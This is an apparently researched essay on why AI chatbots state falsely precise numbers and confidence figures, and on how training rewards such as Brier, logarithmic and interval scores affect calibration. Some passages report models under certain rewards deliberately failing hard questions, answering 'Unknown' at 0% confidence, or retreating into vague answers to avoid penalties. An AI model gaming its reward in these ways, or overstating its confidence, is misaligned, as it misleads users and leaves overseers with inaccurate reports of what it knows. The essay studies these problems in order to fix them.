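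Only 11 of the 42 people given an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, fewer than would be expected if they had picked one of the three possible descriptions at random. They wrongly adopted bad advice at a rate of 41%, compared with 28% for people given accurate confidence figures. The AI's advice was equally good in all three groups, but it raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence figures were accurate, 7.2 points when they were too high and 6.5 points when they were too low. Ten points of miscalibration reduced the benefit by about 40%.

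The participants can't fairly be blamed, because even someone who learned the right answer every time would need to see about 140 answers to have an 80% chance of telling 70% accuracy from a claimed 80%. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave people feedback and told them whether the AI was overconfident. Most then noticed, and fewer followed bad advice. But they also began to distrust its good advice, and their results were no better overall. A warning that a chatbot's percentages are inflated may therefore do little good, because readers can't easily work out the right percentages.

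Accurate confidence figures don't guarantee better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model whose probabilities closely matched its accuracy. People relied on the model more when its displayed confidence was higher, as they should. Their predictions didn't become more accurate, perhaps because they lacked the extra knowledge needed to correct the model when its confidence was low. The display showed confidence as a number out of ten, so one digit was enough to guide people's trust.

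The inflated figures did harm even though people had seen the photograph and could judge it for themselves. Someone asking about a lease may have nothing else to judge the answer by. People also prefer firm answers for their own sake. When Asad and colleagues showed readers pairs of deceptive answers, the readers said in 78% of cases that they would rather follow the one the model had rated as easier to defend.

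### What would justify the second digit

None of these experiments compared "92% confident" with "about 90% confident", and most of the results on models concern much larger differences. A model's confidence figures can rank its answers very well even if the answers it marks 92% are no more likely to be correct than those it marks 90%.

Researchers could test a model's confidence figures as Friedman and colleagues tested those of human forecasters, by rounding them and checking whether the Brier score gets worse. Rounding to ten-point bands would turn both 92% and 97% into 95%. If the score doesn't get worse, the second digit carries no detectable information, and the model should round.

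Rounding would be expected to add only about 0.0008 to the Brier score if the original figures were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly within each band. For a model that is right about 90% of the time, detecting that loss with 80% probability would take roughly 3,400 checked answers. Meyer and colleagues had far fewer, but TriviaQA alone has almost 18,000 questions for this kind of testing. If the model only ever writes 95%, rounding changes nothing and the model correctly gets no credit on the test.

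A model's confidence figure should also stay the same when the request for it is reworded. Rewording the request shifted DeepSeek's and Sonnet's figures by 4 to 8 points, while rounding figures to the middle of a ten-point band shifts them by 2.5 points on average. This suggests that the second digit depends more on the phrasing than on the answer. A developer could ask in several ways and average the results, which might recover a finer signal, but each extra request costs money and takes time.

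The test questions have to resemble the ones people will ask, since Gemini's confidence figures were among the best on one test and 13 points too high on another. A model's figures could be accurate to the percentage point on trivia but not on leases. Showing that they were that accurate on leases would take several thousand lease questions with answers checked by a lawyer.

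## Which stage of training produces the habit and what could change it

Three stages of training could teach a chatbot to write "1,847 dockers" when its sources say "nearly two thousand". The first is pretraining, when the model learns to continue text, and the second is preference training on the choices of raters or AI judges. The third, which many developers add, is training on questions with known answers, where a program marks each answer right or wrong and an admission of ignorance earns nothing. Nobody seems to have counted needless digits at each stage, so the evidence about causes is indirect. Researchers know more about remedies, because several teams have trained models with different rewards and measured the results.

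### What a model learns from text alone

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know one only if it has seen it often enough. Their theorem ties the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The theorem builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the number of things seen only once in a sample. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly, because people who mention a birthday there usually know it.

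For example, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model had evidently learned what a birthday looks like. But it had been through later training as well, so the example doesn't show which stage caused the error.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of stated confidence. It tested Qwen2.5-7B straight after pretraining on questions about a set of paragraphs, often with a necessary paragraph missing. The model got 39.7% right, with a calibration error of 0.53. An error that large suggests the model was consistently overconfident, in which case its average stated confidence was about 93%. So a model can write percentages like "92%" before any feedback training, at least when the prompt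 asks for one. It may be imitating chatbots as well as people, because recent pretraining text contains plenty of chatbot answers.

### What preference training changes

Pradhan and Goley repeated their workplace chats with four versions of OLMo 3, saved at different points in training. The first was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the second also had preference training, and the last two followed successive rounds of reinforcement learning on questions that a program can mark. The table uses Pradhan and Goley's reliance index, on which 0 means ignoring the analyst and 1 means adopting the analyst's figure.

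| Version of OLMo 3 | Gain from a sensible method with valid statistics | Valid minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.61 | +0.02 |
| After preference training | +0.50 | +0.02 |
| After reinforcement learning | +0.61 | +0.05 |
| After later reinforcement learning | +0.67 | +0.06 |

The first column fell by 0.11 during preference training. It should have risen if that stage had taught OLMo to give more weight to statistical language. The model's sensitivity to whether the statistics were possible was near zero before this stage and did not change.

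Pradhan and Goley think the weakness comes from the training text. In published writing, a description of a method usually accompanies better numbers, so it makes sense for a model to give weight to such descriptions. Published statistics are nearly always possible, so a model gets little practice in rejecting impossible ones.

This is evidence against the approval view, but it concerns only how a model responds to numbers it is given. A model could be swayed by someone else's impossible interval and still round its own figures, or the reverse. The comparison also begins after supervised fine-tuning, and developers often take the example answers for that stage from other chatbots that have had preference training. The second column also averages three scenarios. In two of them, the six models in the main experiment were swayed slightly more by impossible statistics than by valid ones, so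 an average near zero could combine less influence from the narrow interval with more influence from the other two flaws. The rise from 0.02 to 0.06 is barely larger than chance would explain.

OLMo's developers publish the same four versions, so a researcher could use them to find which stage of training produces the habit in writing. The researcher would give each version a source that contains only a round number, ask "how many", and count how often the answer adds digits.

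### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guesses

Suppose a model has narrowed the year of a strike to five equally likely candidates, 1909 to 1913. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, naming one of those years has an expected score of 0.2, while "I don't know" scores 0. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, however slim the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers this way. They compare the result to an exam in which a student bluffs with "September 30" instead of writing "Sometime in autumn".

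They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score of an answer is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the 20% guess now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model should decline. With t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. (With t = 0.75 it is three, although the paper prints two.)

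Some national exams already penalize wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues is to state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before answering, so that it can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are serious. They also want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate honesty test would do little good if a model that declined to guess still scored worse on all the others.

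The penalty discourages a made-up year, but it doesn't encourage the model to give a range instead. "Between 1909 and 1913" is true, yet a grader that requires an exact match gives it no points and may even subtract one. The model then scores best by saying "I don't know" and leaving out what it does know. AI judges that mark down correct rounded answers would have the same effect. If the grader gave half a point for a correct five-year range, the range would score better than a guess with a 20% chance of being right, even without a penalty for errors.

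Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then asked it to state its confidence as a percentage. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its calibration error was 0.37, equal to the share of answers it got wrong. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would have the same error. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy was about the same as before training (53.9% against 53.3%), but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which also fits a model that states 100% confidence in every answer.

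For this model at least, the stated confidence was too high after pretraining, and training that graded answers as right or wrong then raised it to the maximum. That increase was a side effect, since the reward didn't depend on the stated percentages. The use of digits may have developed in a similar way, but the experiment didn't measure it.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The information view would rather keep the guess and label it. Damani and colleagues do this by subtracting the Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. If the model states confidence q and its chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out at

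p² − (q − p)².

A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.04 if the model outputs a confidence of 20%, and −0.48 if it outputs 92%. The best policy is to give the most likely year and indicate that the answer is probably wrong.

After this training, the Qwen model's calibration error on the paragraph questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after right-or-wrong training, and its accuracy was almost as high (62.1% against 63.0%). Most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure lowered its error only to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of only 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip the analysis.

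The training carried over only partly to other kinds of question. The calibration error there was 0.21, much better than 0.46, but the model's confidence figures were still off by 21 percentage points on average. They were also inconsistent with each other. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question, the model's confidence in the competing answers could add up to well over 100%.

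### Rewards that teach a model to give up

The details of the reward matter. If a developer uses the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for being right, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with 0% confidence. An honest guess with a 20% chance of being right receives an average penalty of 0.16. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions they used. When rewards of this kind failed, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

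Adding the reward for correctness but doubling the Brier penalty created an incentive to deliberately fail hard questions. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right, and this is negative whenever p is below one half. On the paragraph questions, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to nearly zero on another, so testing the reward only on the first set would have made it look safe.

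Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem. A model must score highest when it reports its honest confidence, and a right answer must never score less than a wrong one, even at zero confidence. The doubled penalty breaks the second condition, because a right answer given with 0% confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. With the single penalty both score 0, so Damani and colleagues' reward just meets that condition.

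They also prove that such rewards are closely related to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Imagine that a model states its confidence c once, and the developer then enters it for the test at every threshold from 0 to 1. It answers wherever the threshold is below c and declines everywhere else. If the threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the total is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and

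−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −c² for a wrong one.

Damani and colleagues used exactly these rewards. The by-product view's remedy is to penalise bad guesses, and the information view's is to make the percentage accurate. Both remedies therefore rest on the same incentive, although one model gives no answer and the other writes "20%".

The proofs describe the behavior that a reward favors, but training doesn't always produce it. One of the rewards that meets both conditions penalizes overconfidence unusually heavily. After training with it, the small Qwen model was well calibrated on one set of mathematics problems, but it answered 33% of the easier problems in another set correctly, compared with 53% after right-or-wrong training.

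*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids deliberate errors in a different way. The model answers first, and the reward then applies only to its stated confidence in that answer. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. At 92% confidence, the penalty is 0.08 for a right answer and 2.5 for a wrong one. At 99%, the penalty for a wrong answer rises to 4.6. The logarithm is therefore much harsher on false near-certainty than the Brier penalty, which never exceeds 1.

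### Why high percentages survive the training

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that both methods share. Before confidence training, three recent small models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one answer in twenty. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model tries that scores well, so it can't strengthen a percentage that the model never writes.

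The team shows that training pushes the model towards a given percentage in proportion to how often the model already writes it. On a question with a 20% chance of success, "20%" scores about 0.56 better than "95%". But if the model writes "20%" once in a thousand attempts and "95%" the rest of the time, the push towards "20%" is only about 0.0006. In practice, the model shifts between a few high values until its average confidence looks right. When Qwen3-8B had been trained with the Brier reward, its accuracy fell about four times as much as its average confidence from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems.

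Their remedy is a round of fine-tuning beforehand that gets the model used to the whole scale. It answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result. If 30% of the attempts succeed, the right answers get 65% and the wrong ones 15%, which average out at 30%. The team then picks equal numbers of examples for each target, and trains the model on the reasoning only where the answer was right, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

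| Training | Right, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59% | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Correctness plus Brier reward | 65% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 67% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic reward for confidence | 66% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 68% | 0.14 | 0.19 |

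All the training problems were mathematical, and right-or-wrong marking again made calibration worse on other subjects. The new rewards reduced calibration error more than they improved the model's ability to pick out its mistakes. On the non-mathematical subjects, AUROC, which measures that ability, was 0.64 after right-or-wrong training, 0.69 with the Brier reward, and 0.71 with the Brier reward and fine-tuning. Much of the benefit on those subjects came from lowering inflated percentages in general, which helps a reader judge how far to trust the model overall but doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

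Wang and colleagues also compared a confidence scale that allowed every whole percentage, such as 92%, with one that allowed only multiples of five. Without the fine-tuning, the reported results were identical on both scales. With it, the finer scale reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.12 to 0.09, so the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy slightly better. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.86.

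### Scoring a range instead of a number

For quantities, a model can express doubt directly by giving a range, and there is a proper scoring rule for ranges too. The interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

score = width + (2/α) × distance missed.

A lower score is better, and α is the share of misses that the requested confidence allows, so for a 90% range α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Suppose the true number of strikers was 1,900. The range "1,840 to 1,850" has a width of 10 and misses by 50, so it scores 10 + 20 × 50 = 1,010. The range "1,700 to 2,000" contains the true number, so it scores only its width, 300. "Between 0 and 10,000" also contains the true number, but scores 10,000.

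The multiplier rewards an honest range. Raising the top of the range by one docker always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes 20 points if the true number is above the range. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the true number has more than a one in twenty chance of being above the range. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side and contains the true number 90% of the time.

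Current models give ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about the near future, such as the size of the year's silver shortage, and let them search a collection of older news. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the right answer 79.1% of the time, and the worst 61.5%. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000. The ranges were wider where the models' estimates were worse, and when the models were asked for more confidence. GPT-4o-mini had not widened its ranges when asked for more confidence in the overprecision study.

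Coverage alone doesn't settle which model is best. GPT-5.1 caught slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better interval score, because it put its ranges in more sensible places. (The researchers calculated the score on logarithms, as otherwise a few questions about billions would have swamped the rest.)

A developer can also widen a model's ranges after it gives them, without any training. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave small models Fermi problems in which the answer is a power of ten, like the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the truth about 65% of the time. The researchers took 500 questions with known answers, found the margin that would have made 99% of those ranges correct, and extended both ends of every new range by that amount. Coverage rose to about 99%, and the interval score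 fell by 54% for GPT-4o-mini and by 59% on average across three models.

However, every range gets the same extra margin, even where the model knows the answer well. The guarantee also holds only if new questions resemble the old ones, and people ask chatbots about all kinds of subjects. Both teams used the interval score only to test models, so how a chatbot would behave after training on it is unknown.

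### The pull towards vagueness

Any reward that punishes errors gives a model a reason to say less. In the strike example, the reward used by Damani and colleagues is worth 0.04 for an honest guess at the year. But if the grader also accepts "in the twentieth century", a model that says this with full confidence earns the maximum reward of 1 for a perfectly calibrated but nearly useless answer. Their experiments mostly avoided this problem because the paragraph questions required an exact match, which gives no credit for a correct range.

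The interval score, where lower is better, handles the same case better. If the five years are equally likely, "1909 to 1913" scores 4. Naming only 1911 misses by 1.2 years on average and scores 24, while "1900 to 1999" scores 99. The range that matches the model's uncertainty therefore beats both a falsely precise year and an evasively wide range. For the many facts that aren't quantities, a grader could give more credit to more specific answers, as Ellinger and Groh did with dates and places. The developer still has to decide how much a specific answer is worth, and no formula can decide it because it depends on what the reader wants the answer for.

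Tan and colleagues also leave open what a model should do when the available evidence doesn't answer a question. It could say that the evidence is insufficient and be 100% confident of that, or offer a guess and mark it close to 0%. For the strike, the first seems better, because the chatbot can be sure that "surviving accounts record only that nearly two thousand joined", while "1,847, with 1% confidence" spreads an invented number.

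A grader also has to recognise that the first answer is better. Raters who strongly prefer direct answers may not, so a developer who adds a confidence reward but keeps the old preference data could end up rewarding opposite behaviours.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' published guidance covers confidence but contains little about numerical precision. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rank responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By default, models should express doubt in ordinary words, using percentages or intervals when a user asks or the context calls for them. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026), Claude should be calibrated and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

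Like Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI ranks silence above a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify by how much, so the ranking doesn't set a confidence level below which a model should stop guessing.

A bare "1,847 dockers" arguably breaks both companies' rules, since it implies a count that nobody made. But a rater or an AI judge would have to infer this from a general principle about confidence, and the sentence contains no confident words to object to. It would be easier to apply an explicit rule that a model should give a figure no more exactly than its best source does, and should show the inputs for any figure it calculates itself.
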